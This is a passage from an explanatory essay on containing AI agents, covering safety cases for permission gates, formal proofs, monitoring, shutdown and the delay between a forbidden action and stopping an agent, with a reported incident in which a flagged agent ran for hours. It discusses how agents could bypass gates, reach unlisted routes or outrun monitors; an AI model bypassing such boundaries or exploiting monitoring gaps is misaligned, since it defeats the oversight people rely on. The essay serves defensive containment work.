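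The weak point is the judgment that the harm is small. It must account for everything the agent can reach, not just its intended task. If the website agent can also run a shell on a machine that holds customers' passwords, a bypass could expose them irreversibly. Small harms also add up when thousands of agents run behind the same faulty gate. The developer therefore needs evidence about the routes open to the agent even to show that a less demanding case is appropriate.

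The argument for proving that the boundary works is strong when a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, because an adversary can look for the one input that the tests missed. seL4 and Cedar are precedents for such proofs, and AI systems can now write them, so leaving a small, critical gate unproved is becoming harder to justify.

But a proof can't cover a learned judge, and it takes the inventory and other assumptions as given. A sensible requirement would be to prove the parts that have a clear specification, then test the assumptions and try to break the whole system.

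Some organisations hold that even strong evidence about the boundary is not enough without monitoring and a way to shut the system down. OpenAI concluded from its own experience that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to 日本時事新聞. It now monitors most uses of its frontier models, including every internal use that involves tools. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green mostly assesses other people's arguments, but he is clearly worried about the record so far and warns that the known incidents may be "just the tip of the iceberg".

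Monitoring can help because every argument about a boundary leaves some doubt, and an independent recorder might reveal an unlisted route when an agent first uses it. But monitoring and shutdown are controls too, so they need their own evidence. Developers have to show that the monitor covers every sink and detects forbidden actions, and that the shutdown reaches every copy of the agent.

A containment claim that relies on monitoring also has to include a measurement of the whole delay, from the forbidden action to the moment the agent stops. In one incident in September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. Even a 35-second delay would let an agent that makes 1,000 requests a second send 35,000. Monitoring can greatly limit harm that builds up slowly, but it helps much less when the first forbidden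 request contains a password.
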